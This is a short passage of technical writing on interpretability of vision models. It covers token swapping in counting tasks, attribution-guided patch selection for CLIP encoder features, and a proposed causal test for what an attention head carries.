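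The middle-layer token influences the count but does not hold it. When the source picture had three shapes and the target had one, swapping the token of the shape they shared raised the count to 2 but never to 3.

Attribution can still help find a better description of a feature. Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches back until a feature of CLIP's encoder became active again. They needed fewer patches when they chose them by attribution than when they chose patches where the feature fires. The gain was only modest for features that fire in the same place as the image content that activates them, as most early-layer features do.

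Researchers could correctly measure a head's large effect on the class score and still be wrong about what the head carries, so the description needs a separate test. If someone says that a head in layer 2 of 12 carries edges, then replacing its output with its output for an image with the same edges but different colours should leave the class score almost unchanged, while using an image with the same colours but different edges should change the score.
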